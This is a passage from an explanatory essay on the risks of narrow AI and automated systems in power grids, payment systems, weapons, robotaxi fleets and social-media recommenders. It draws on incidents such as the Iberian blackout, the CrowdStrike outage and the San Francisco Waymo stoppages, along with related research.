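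Load shedding failed for a different reason. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* says the frequency had dropped to 48 cycles a second when the automatic systems began to cut off customers. The panel confirmed that these systems worked as designed, but their designers had mainly planned for a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers helps with a shortage, but it also reduces the flow through the lines, which raises the voltage. EPRI warns that this can speed up a collapse on a grid with too little voltage control. A narrow safeguard can therefore work as designed and still worsen a type of failure its designers did not expect.

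An AI system that replaced one relay would have the same small authority, since it could open only the same breakers. Engineers could no longer predict its response to every reading, and would need a good reason to accept that. An AI system that could open every breaker in a region might have the same task description, "disconnect equipment when readings are dangerous", but it would be a much greater risk because one bad output could black out the region.

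### AI in grid control

Grid companies use machine learning to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. Industrial operators more broadly use it to predict when equipment will need repair, to advise control-room staff and, in some cases, to help run the equipment. The fullest official guidance on these uses is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 3 December 2025 with partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. This voluntary guidance covers water works and factories as well as grids, because *operational technology* means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

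The agencies describe AI uses at several distances from the equipment. Closest to it, some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models that detect unusual readings, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. One level up, models check for early signs of a fault and alert an operator. Others use records from a whole site to plan maintenance or recommend actions to staff. Large language models mostly run on the company's business network, sometimes using data exported from the equipment. Some suppliers also build models into their products, for example to predict how a grid's frequency will change.

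CISA and its partners advise operators to limit what AI can do without a person in the loop when it directly affects control. They warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices, and that AI may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing requirements. They also expect AI to increase the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

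A person in the loop would not have helped in the last 27 seconds before the Iberian grid collapsed. The European panel recommended that automatic controls, rather than people, switch the shunt reactors. This is compatible with keeping a person in the loop for AI if ordinary automation, which engineers can test thoroughly, handles the fastest actions and AI handles only slower ones that people have time to check. CISA's guidance similarly recommends setting limits on safe behaviour and falling back to conventional automation or manual control when an AI system's outputs go outside them.

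On a grid, the fallback has to work immediately, and staff have to keep the skill to use it. The agencies suggest training operators to check a model's output against other sensors or what they can see and hear. They also prefer designs that send data from the control network to the AI system without giving the system permanent access to that network. An attacker who took over such a system could give staff bad advice but could not operate a switch.

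One of the guidance's examples shows how easy it is to underestimate the risk of an advisory system. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk the example lists is that the company might replace equipment too early. But the model could also miss a failure. If the company had cut routine inspections because it trusted the model, the generator might break down without warning on a day when the grid had little spare capacity.

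### How a payment failure spreads

Banks settle large payments to each other through accounts at a central bank. In a *real-time gross settlement* system, each payment settles individually and immediately, so a bank can pay only if it has enough money in its account or can borrow from the central bank for the day. Keeping a large balance is expensive, so banks use the payments they receive to fund the ones they make. If one bank delays its payments, it can leave other banks without enough money to make theirs.

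Suppose banks A, B and C each start the day with £50 million and owe £50 million to each of the other two, which makes six payments in all. On a normal day all six can settle, because the money circulates. One morning, A's software can receive payments but not send them. B and C both pay A as usual, and A now holds all £150 million. B and C have nothing left, so the fault at A also stops the two payments between them.

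B and C can prevent this by holding back their payments to A as soon as they notice the fault. B then pays C, and C pays B. Again, only two of the six payments settle, but B and C still have £50 million each and can keep doing business with each other. The failure affects only payments to and from A.

Banks can also cause the problem by holding money back. Suppose nothing is wrong with A, but each of the three banks decides never to let its balance fall below £10 million. None of them can now make the first £50 million payment, so all six payments wait, even though settling them all would leave every bank with the balance it started with. Many settlement systems have software that finds circles of waiting payments like this and settles them together.

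### Lost service and lost money

A payment failure may cut people off from their money temporarily or lose it altogether. On 20 October 2014, the Bank of England's system for settling large payments was down for most of the working day. Staff restored it in the afternoon and kept it open into the evening, and the banks settled the day's payments before it closed. A review by the accounting firm Deloitte traced the failure to defects in earlier software changes. Some people buying homes that day had to wait for their money to arrive, but the outage did not misdirect any payments.

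When a bank makes a payment by mistake, as Citibank did to Revlon's lenders, the money may be lost even though the payment system works, because settlement is final.

The largest possible harm also differs. If a bank has £2 billion in its account and can borrow another £1 billion during the day, a faulty program can send out at most £3 billion before payments stop, as long as the central bank enforces the limit and no new money comes in. But this doesn't limit the harm from payments that the program fails to send. A bank with £3 billion available might send and receive £20 billion in a day by using the same money several times, and every customer expecting part of that could be affected.

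A payment system is much safer to stop than a power grid, because stopping it leaves the balances intact. If a bank suspects that its software is misdirecting money, it can switch the software off and send urgent payments by hand. A delay of ten minutes is usually harmless, and even several hours may be tolerable if the central bank stays open late. After a few days, though, firms might be unable to pay wages or suppliers, and the outage could cause financial losses.

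### AI as a cash manager

A bank's cash manager decides which payments to send now and which to hold. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, published an experiment on whether AI could help. The experiment gave this narrow job to a general-purpose system, a version of ChatGPT designed for reasoning.

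The researchers gave the model simulated payment scenarios with competing payments and sudden shortages of money. They tested whether it would keep a reserve, send the most important payments first when money was tight, and balance speed sensibly against the amount of money it used. According to *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems*, the Bank of Canada's version of the paper, the model closely matched the main practices of a prudent cash manager without special training. The model only made recommendations, so no real money moved.

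This is encouraging evidence about the quality of the advice, but much weaker evidence about whether failures would stay local, because advice that is prudent for one bank may be bad for the others. In the three-bank example, each bank that insisted on a £10 million reserve was managing its own risk sensibly, but together they stopped all six payments. To test whether failures stay local, researchers could put AI managers in charge of several simulated banks at once, make one bank fail, and count the payments that still go through between the others.

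The International Monetary Fund has warned that AI agents that make payments could act in unison and put the system under stress if they rely on similar models and signals, according to Payment Expert's *IMF argues against AI payments* (2026). The Fund also sees possible benefits, such as lower costs and faster transactions, and says the use of such agents has so far been experimental.

For now, a bank can get most of the benefit from an AI cash manager while giving it little authority. The system could reorder routine payments on its own but need approval to hold any payment for more than, say, 30 minutes. A limit on the size of each payment would not be enough, because the system can also do harm by holding payments back.

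### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Weapons differ from grids and payment systems because they are built to do harm. Even without malfunctioning, a weapon could harm everyone its warhead can reach. A narrow task doesn't reduce this largest possible harm, since a missile that can only fly to a point and explode is already about as narrow as a machine can be.

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. In the first weeks of the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an enemy missile that homes in on radar. The unit fired, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

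The soldiers who fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Their unit had no working data link to the wider air-defence network, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft. The Tornado's identification signal was apparently not working either. The soldiers were supervising the weapon, but they had little independent information to check its classification against. They also believed the missile was coming for them, so waiting seemed more dangerous than firing.

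An earlier Patriot failure shows that failing to fire can also be deadly. In 1991, a Patriot unit failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The software had gradually lost precision because it had run for a long time without a restart. A defensive weapon can therefore lead to deaths on its own side by firing at the wrong target or by failing to fire at the right one, and designers who reduce one risk may increase the other.

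### Two explanations of military accidents

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, applied Perrow's theory to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Scharre argued that such weapons are complex and tightly coupled, so some accidents are practically unavoidable. He also stressed how much damage a faulty weapon might do before anyone could stop it. A person who has to approve each attack can refuse the next one after a bad shot, but an autonomous weapon might repeat the mistake until it ran out of ammunition.

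An enemy will try to make a weapon fail, which is a problem power stations don't usually face. Scharre pointed out that adversaries will hack weapons, deceive their sensors and act in ways that no test included. Two opposing autonomous systems might also react to each other faster than people could follow, much as trading programs did in the Flash Crash. Engineers can use past records to estimate how often a valve sticks, but an enemy who finds a weakness will exploit it as often as possible. A low failure rate in tests is therefore weak evidence that a weapon will rarely fail in combat.

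*Machine Failing*, a 2024 article, instead attributes many military accidents to the way armed forces buy software. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and the people who will use it are often consulted only at the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. The article cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affected safety were made in the earliest stage of design.

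Consulting users late leads to accidents in several ways. Users get confusing controls. An early Patriot interface was so sensitive that, according to an army psychologist who tested it, an insect could change the settings by landing on it. Developers also don't learn how soldiers will use the system. And when users discover a danger, the contractor may be unable or unwilling to fix it.

Dhahran is the article's strongest example against Perrow. Specialists had already written a correction for the timing error, but they gave it a low priority because they didn't expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The cause was simple and well understood, so the failure was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. Better communication between the army and the contractor could have prevented it.

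The article applies its theory to four cases. Three are accidents: the 2003 Patriot shootings, the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988, and the collision of the USS *John McCain* with a tanker in 2017, in which ten sailors died. The fourth is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where developers repeatedly updated planning software with help from its users. The contrast supports the theory, but four cases can't show how many accidents a better buying process would prevent. The Kabul software planned flights and did not fire weapons, so it may have succeeded partly because its task was easier.

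The two explanations partly agree. Perrow himself thought that most accidents were preventable component failures, and Dhahran could be one of them. *Machine Failing* concedes that even developers who work closely with users may not foresee every situation, and notes that missile defences need very different software settings in tests and in real use. Better development would remove many flaws that somebody already knows about, but it would help less against an enemy looking for undiscovered ones. For those, limits on how far and how long a weapon can act matter more.

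### A defensive gun and a roaming munition

Two equally autonomous weapons can differ in such limits. Suppose a ship's gun automatically shoots at incoming missiles up to 2 kilometres away. It covers about 13 square kilometres, and the crew can see most of that area, keep friendly aircraft out of it, and switch the gun off. A roaming munition flies around looking for a target and then dives into it. If it can fly at 100 kilometres an hour for two hours, it could end up anywhere within 200 kilometres, an area of more than 125,000 square kilometres.

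The munition can reach roughly 10,000 times as much ground as the gun, but it isn't 10,000 times as harmful, because it carries one warhead and the gun may fire thousands of rounds. The larger area matters because nobody can know in advance who will be there. The people who launched it may also lose contact with it, and then they can't call it back. A designer could shrink the area by making the munition land or disarm itself after ten minutes, or by keeping it within a fixed boundary. If an attacker could alter that boundary by interfering with the munition's navigation, a small fuel tank would be a more dependable limit.

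Defensive weapons can still cover a large area. Patriot missiles, for example, can hit aircraft many kilometres away, in airspace that friendly pilots also use. The ship's gun is easier to control because it has a short range, the crew can see its surroundings, and little else resembles its targets.

US policy treats the two types of weapon differently. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this review some systems that people supervise and use to defend a base or vehicle against sudden attacks. The ship's gun would probably qualify for the exemption and the roaming munition would not, though the directive bans neither.

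Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in late 2026. The convention's members decide by consensus, so even one country can block a binding treaty.

The harm from a weapon's mistake may also extend well beyond the people it hits, because the other side may think the attack was deliberate. *Machine Failing* describes an accident at sea as one of the most likely triggers of a war between the United States and China. False alarms in nuclear warning systems, such as one in the United States in 1979, carry the same danger on the largest scale. An estimate of the largest possible harm is incomplete if it counts only the damage within the warhead's blast radius and not the other side's response.

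### How the three domains compare

| | Power grid | Payment system | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible harm | Loss of the whole connected grid and everything that depends on it | Wrong payments up to the funds available, plus the effects of missing payments | Everyone within reach, plus any retaliation |
| How failures spread | Changes in power flow and voltage disconnect more equipment | Banks run short of money that others owe them | Other forces react to the attack |
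| Time to serious harm | Seconds | Minutes for wrong payments, hours or days for an outage | Seconds or minutes |
| Effect of stopping | Blackout, unless something else takes over | Delay, with balances intact | Usually safe, except under attack |
| What people can restore | Power, within hours or days | Late payments, and some mistaken ones | Equipment, but not lives |

A rule that an AI system must stop whenever its readings look wrong would therefore have different effects in each domain. It suits a payment program, whose owner can usually wait, and a roaming munition, because a missed target is normally better than a wrong one. On a ship under missile attack, the same rule could get the crew killed, so the ship's gun needs operators who can take over at once. A grid controller needs conventional equipment that is already running and can keep the power on when the controller stops.

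## One system deployed everywhere

When a robotaxi meets a situation its software can't handle, the safest response is usually to stop. One stopped car blocks a lane for a few minutes while other drivers go round it. But if hundreds stop in one city on the same afternoon, they can hold up buses, ambulances and fire engines, even though each car has done what its designers intended. The total harm is then much greater than the harm from one stopped car multiplied by the number of cars.

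Copies of an AI system can fail together because they share code, training data, updates and suppliers. A *common-mode failure* is the failure of many units at once from one shared cause, whereas in a cascade each failure causes the next. Disconnecting units from each other protects against cascades but not against a flaw that every unit contains.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers have a simple way to calculate the risk, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s. His *beta-factor model* assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures have a common cause and strike every unit at once, while the rest are independent. If q is the probability that a particular unit fails on a given day, then

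probability that all units fail together = β × q

Two hypothetical fleets each have 1,000 vehicles, and each vehicle has a 0.001 chance of failing on any day. All failures are independent in one fleet, while 1 per cent of failures have a common cause in the other.

| | All failures independent | 1% of failures common |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 100,000 |

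If the failures are independent, the chance of more than ten in one day is one in 100 million. If they share a cause, the whole fleet stops about once in 274 years on average. If 100 cities each had a fleet like this, with separate causes of failure, one of the fleets would stop completely about every three years.

The operator can't easily tell which kind of fleet it has, because good records of ordinary breakdowns give very little information about β. Over ten years the operator would record about 3,650 single failures, and even with β at 1 per cent there would be a 96 per cent chance that the whole fleet had never stopped at once.

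The model is crude, because real common failures often affect only part of a fleet. It also treats β as a fixed number. That is a reasonable approximation for pumps and valves, which wear out at different times, but software doesn't wear out. Two identical copies that receive the same input in the same state will normally make the same mistake. They usually fail at different times only because they are in different situations, and that protection disappears when an event such as a faulty update or a power cut puts every copy in the same unusual situation at once.

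### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. Falcon includes machine-learning models, but the part that failed on 19 July 2024 used ordinary rules, comparing activity on each computer with patterns that CrowdStrike sent in data files. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Windows computers crashed if they had a recent version of Falcon and received the file during those 78 minutes.

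CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a type of pattern, introduced in February, that had 21 fields, although the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. At first, every pattern of this type had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so Falcon did not need the missing value. One of the patterns released on 19 July had a real criterion in that field. Falcon tried to read the missing value, went past the end of its data in memory, and crashed the whole computer, because it runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

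CrowdStrike's tests could not have revealed this, since they also used a wildcard in the 21st field. A separate program that checked files before release approved the new file because it relied on the definition, which listed 21 fields. CrowdStrike says it trusted the new patterns partly because four earlier ones of the same type had worked in March and April. But those four all had a wildcard in the 21st field, so running them on millions of computers for months gave no evidence about patterns without one.

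Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, an average of about 109,000 for every minute the file was available. This was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but the effects were broad because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Airlines, for example, were still recovering the next day, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*.

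Withdrawing the file protected only the machines that had not yet received it. The fix for the others was to start them in safe mode and delete the file. If each manual repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million machines would take more than 2 million hours of work. A company's technicians can easily repair one computer, but if 2,000 fail together, ten technicians need 50 hours, and there may be no spare machines in the meantime. The harm from a single failed copy was brief and easily reversed partly because the other copies were working.

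CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) states that the number of its Windows sensors online had returned to more than 97 per cent of the pre-update level by 24 July, and about 99 per cent by 29 July. These percentages seem to include computers that never crashed, so they probably overstate how quickly the crashed ones were repaired.

Macs and Linux computers were unaffected. An airline with a mix of operating systems at its check-in desks would have kept some desks open.

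### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

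Waymo's data for the state regulator listed 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice, a San Francisco news outlet. The count covers stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. A company spokesperson told The Voice that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, gives a figure of more than 1,500 stalled cars, but this seems to confuse stoppages with vehicles. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the company's whole Bay Area fleet at a little over 800 cars, which would mean that most of the fleet encountered the same problem.

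The confirmation rule was a sensible precaution for one car. Waymo introduced it when it had fewer cars, and says it worked well in smaller outages. A hypothetical example shows why it might fail in a large one. Ten remote workers who each need 30 seconds to answer a request can together answer 20 a minute. If each of 800 cars asks for help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive every minute, and the workers can keep up. But if a power cut makes each car ask again five minutes after its last answer, the workers still answer only 20 a minute, and a car waits about 35 minutes on average. The cars and workers perform as well as before, but there are too few workers because the company assumed the cars would need help at different times.

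The telephone line for the emergency services had a similar problem. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times and once took 53 minutes to reach a Waymo representative, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. It also reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco concedes that its records don't fully show how the cars affected emergency response.

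Some of the cars also blocked each other, so a small cascade followed the common cause. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. Remote staff may find this difficult if their software presents each car as a separate problem.

### The stoppage in Wuhan and other shared failures

At about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan, China, began to report that robotaxis run by the internet company Baidu had stopped in the road. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 cars stopped and that the police blamed a "system malfunction". Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. According to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi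 outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, the police said nobody was hurt, and local media reported that some passengers were inside for nearly two hours.

The cause remains uncertain. The Chinese news article *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网, 2026) says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. But Baidu had still not published an explanation when the service partly reopened about four months later, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The 凤凰网 article also reports several rear-end collisions and puts the number of stopped cars slightly lower, at about 80 to 100.

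If the lost connection was the cause, each car's safe response was unsafe for the city because all the cars depended on the same computers. A draft Chinese national standard, which 凤凰网 also describes, would address this by requiring cars to handle a lost connection without remote help. Other companies were also affected when China suspended its authorisation of robotaxis for several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*).

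Waymo had more failures that affected several cars in 2026. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into the same construction closure on a Californian freeway. Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then paused freeway rides in every city (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. Later that month, it paused its San Francisco service after a storm left several cars stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

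### Whether different systems make different mistakes

One remedy is to use systems from different developers, so that a flaw in one does not affect the rest. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

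Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would produce by chance, and on some inputs eight failed. Several programmers had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem, even though they had not copied from each other.

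The experiment shows that an engineer can't take three programs that each fail once in 1,000 times and multiply the probabilities to get a one-in-a-billion chance that all three fail together. Diversity can still help, because most failures affected only one program and a majority vote among three would usually have corrected them. The programs were short exercises by students, so the factor of ten does not carry over to other software.

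AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so buying from two suppliers does not guarantee that their systems will fail independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Chance alone would give about 33 per cent, because each question had three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes even when their makers and designs differed. These were general-purpose language models, and narrow systems trained on separate data might share fewer errors.

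Suppliers may also share a less visible dependency. Kolt and colleagues note that many applications rely on the same *foundation model*, a large model that developers adapt to different tasks, and that a minor defect in it can spread to all of them. Similarly, two robotaxi companies with different software could both stop at once if they used the same mobile network and it failed.

### Algorithmic monoculture

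Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that sharing a system can do harm even without a dramatic failure. They studied *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms take turns hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with a shared program or with its own staff, who are somewhat less accurate but make mistakes independently of the other firm's staff.

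When two firms rank applicants with the same program and one hires the program's first choice, the other takes the next name on the list. If the second firm used its own staff instead, they would judge the remaining applicants afresh. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the two firms together can end up with worse employees when both use the program, even though it is more accurate than either firm's staff. Each firm still does better by using it whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to stop. The result depends on the program being only moderately better than the staff, and if it were nearly perfect, both firms should use it.

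### What a shared system does better

Using several different systems has a drawback, because a developer can test one system more thoroughly than ten on the same budget. According to Sataua, Waymo says over 270 million miles its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, cautions that the software keeps changing, so today's version may differ from the one that drove many of those miles.

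A shared system can be safer on average even if, on rare occasions, it fails everywhere at once. Suppose 1,000 human drivers have one injury crash a week between them, and a shared system prevents 82 per cent of these, or about 43 a year. A fault that caused an injury crash in all 1,000 cars at once would cancel roughly 23 years of that benefit. If such a fault occurred only once in 274 years, as in the earlier example, the shared system would still be far safer on average. But its worst day would be much worse, and 1,000 crashes in a day would overwhelm hospitals that can treat one a week.

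A company can also repair a shared system everywhere at once. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo began sending all its cars an update with more information about outages, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake does not improve anyone else's driving. But a repair that doesn't work leaves every copy with the flaw. Waymo had already paused freeway rides and made corrections after similar incidents in May, but regulators say its cars continued to enter construction zones.

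### Releasing updates in stages

The ability to update every copy at once also made the CrowdStrike failure so large. In a *staged release*, a developer first sends an update to a small group, often called the *canary* group, and checks for problems before sending it to larger groups. CrowdStrike already did this for new versions of Falcon's code, which customers could also delay, but not for the pattern files. It has since begun staging those files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

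Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to 0.1 per cent of the 8.5 million machines at first, to 1 per cent after an hour, to 10 per cent after two hours and to the rest after three. With the same response time of 78 minutes, the file would have reached 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. If staff had noticed the crashes and responded within the first hour, it would have reached only 8,500.

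The first group has to be large and varied enough to reveal the fault. If an update crashes one computer in 1,000, a group of 100 has only a 10 per cent chance of including one that crashes, while a group of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance. The wait also has to be longer than the fault takes to appear. Under the schedule above, a fault that takes four hours to appear would already be on every machine by then.

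Delaying an update is risky when it protects against something urgent. CrowdStrike designed its pattern files to respond quickly to new attacks, and a computer that hasn't received the latest file may be open to an attack that updated computers can detect. A developer could reasonably use shorter stages for an urgent update, but the 2024 file crashed machines so quickly that even a short first stage would have helped.

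Staged release does little to catch a flaw that appears only in a rare event. Waymo's confirmation rule had worked in smaller outages, so releasing it to a few cars first would probably not have exposed the problem. To find such flaws, an operator has to simulate the rare event. For example, it could simulate a power cut across the whole fleet and count how many requests its staff can answer.

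## Small harms to very many people

*Diffuse harm* is small for each person and large only when summed over many people or a long time, so it is much harder to notice than hundreds of robotaxis stopping on one afternoon. It can also come from a system that hasn't failed. A coal-fired power station that never has an accident still releases soot every day, which can shorten the lives of people nearby even though no doctor can trace a particular death to it.

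Perrow deliberately left out this kind of harm. He counted future generations among the possible victims of an accident. But according to the Ohio University summary of *Normal Accidents*, he excluded "run-of-the-mill pollution" because normal releases are not accidents. The reviewer points out that this also excludes the main damage from burning fossil fuels. The theory covers an explosion at a refinery but not the greenhouse gases from the fuel it sells. This is a reasonable limit for a theory of accidents, but anyone who used it as a general test of safety could approve a system that did great harm while working as designed.

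The narrow AI system most studied as a possible source of small harms to very many people is the *recommender*, the program that chooses which posts or videos a social media user sees next.

### How an engagement-based recommender works

For each post it might show, the program predicts how likely this particular user is to respond in various ways. In April 2023, Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of response, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*. They included retweeting, replying, and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's program reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. The program multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest scores first:

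score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The company chooses the weights. When Twitter published much of its code in 2023, the documentation gave a like a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a retweet | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a friend's dog | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.245 |
| Insult aimed at a politician | 5% | 2% | 4% | 0.585 |

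The insult ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. Weights can also be negative. Twitter gave a report of abuse a weight of −369, so even a 0.1 per cent chance that the user would report the insult would lower its score to 0.216 and put the photo first.

The user's response then becomes data for the next round of training. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop that many researchers suspect. Users respond to posts that agree with their politics, the program treats the response as a sign of interest and shows them more of the same, and they become more hostile to the other side. This could result from the weights and from what people tend to respond to, without anyone intending it.

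### Why a recommender passes most of the tests

Each output of a recommender is the position of a post on a screen. The output is only advice, because the user can scroll past the post, and one unwelcome post does hardly any harm. Under the US military standard, the recommender would probably get the least critical index, because it neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information. Its developer could also make a good case that it qualifies for Aguirre's safe harbor for narrow systems, since ranking posts is a fixed and limited task.

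Suppose, for illustration, that a recommender with 3 billion users causes serious harm to one user in 100,000 each year, or 30,000 people. If every user saw 158 posts a day, the average among Piccardi and colleagues' participants, the recommender would seriously harm one person for every 5.8 billion posts it showed. A reviewer who checked posts one at a time would never find the problem, and the harm would not appear in a regulator's count of accidents.

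The adversary test of Williams and Yampolskiy gives a less reassuring result if the analyst applies it to the whole system instead of one output. Someone who controlled what 3 billion people saw could spread a false evacuation order or try to swing an election, so the largest possible harm is very large. But the test concerns deliberate misuse, whereas the 30,000 people in the example are harmed on ordinary days, with the company in full control.

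The rate of one in 100,000 is invented. Experiments could test whether real recommenders do anything like this much harm, but the experiments so far have mostly studied politics.

### What ranking does to a political feed

Researchers usually report such effects in standard deviations (SD). If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.1 SD moves someone from the middle of a group to ahead of 54 per cent of it.

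Milli and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The tweets chosen by the ranking expressed more anger than the most recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling somewhat worse about those opponents (by 0.17).

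People can evidently spend longer on a feed whose political content they would rather not see, so time spent does not show that the ranking gives them what they want. Twitter's own tests had shown that users spent more time on the site with the ranking. When Milli and colleagues asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it, users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed (0.06 SD), but rated the ranked political tweets lower (0.18 SD).

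Asking users what they want may not solve the problem either. When the researchers simulated a feed of the tweets each user had rated highest, it contained less anger and hostility, mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a real platform might do better.

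The study measured feelings immediately after each tweet, and those feelings may not last. Piccardi and colleagues ran a longer experiment with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US election campaign. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, it moved these posts far down the feeds of one group and added more of them to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds were unchanged.

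Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended it 2.5 points colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the national trend. Participants' anger and sadness changed while they were reading but not in the survey afterwards. The research later appeared in *Science*, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

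The experiment is good evidence that hostile posts affect people, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. The experiment also doesn't measure what X's own ranking does, because it changed the number of hostile posts directly. Piccardi and colleagues suspect that the ranking amplifies hostile posts because political posts get more engagement than others. But they found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones.

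### Turning the algorithm off, and on

The largest experiments found much less. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though on Facebook they also saw less abuse. Yet their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues note in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026).

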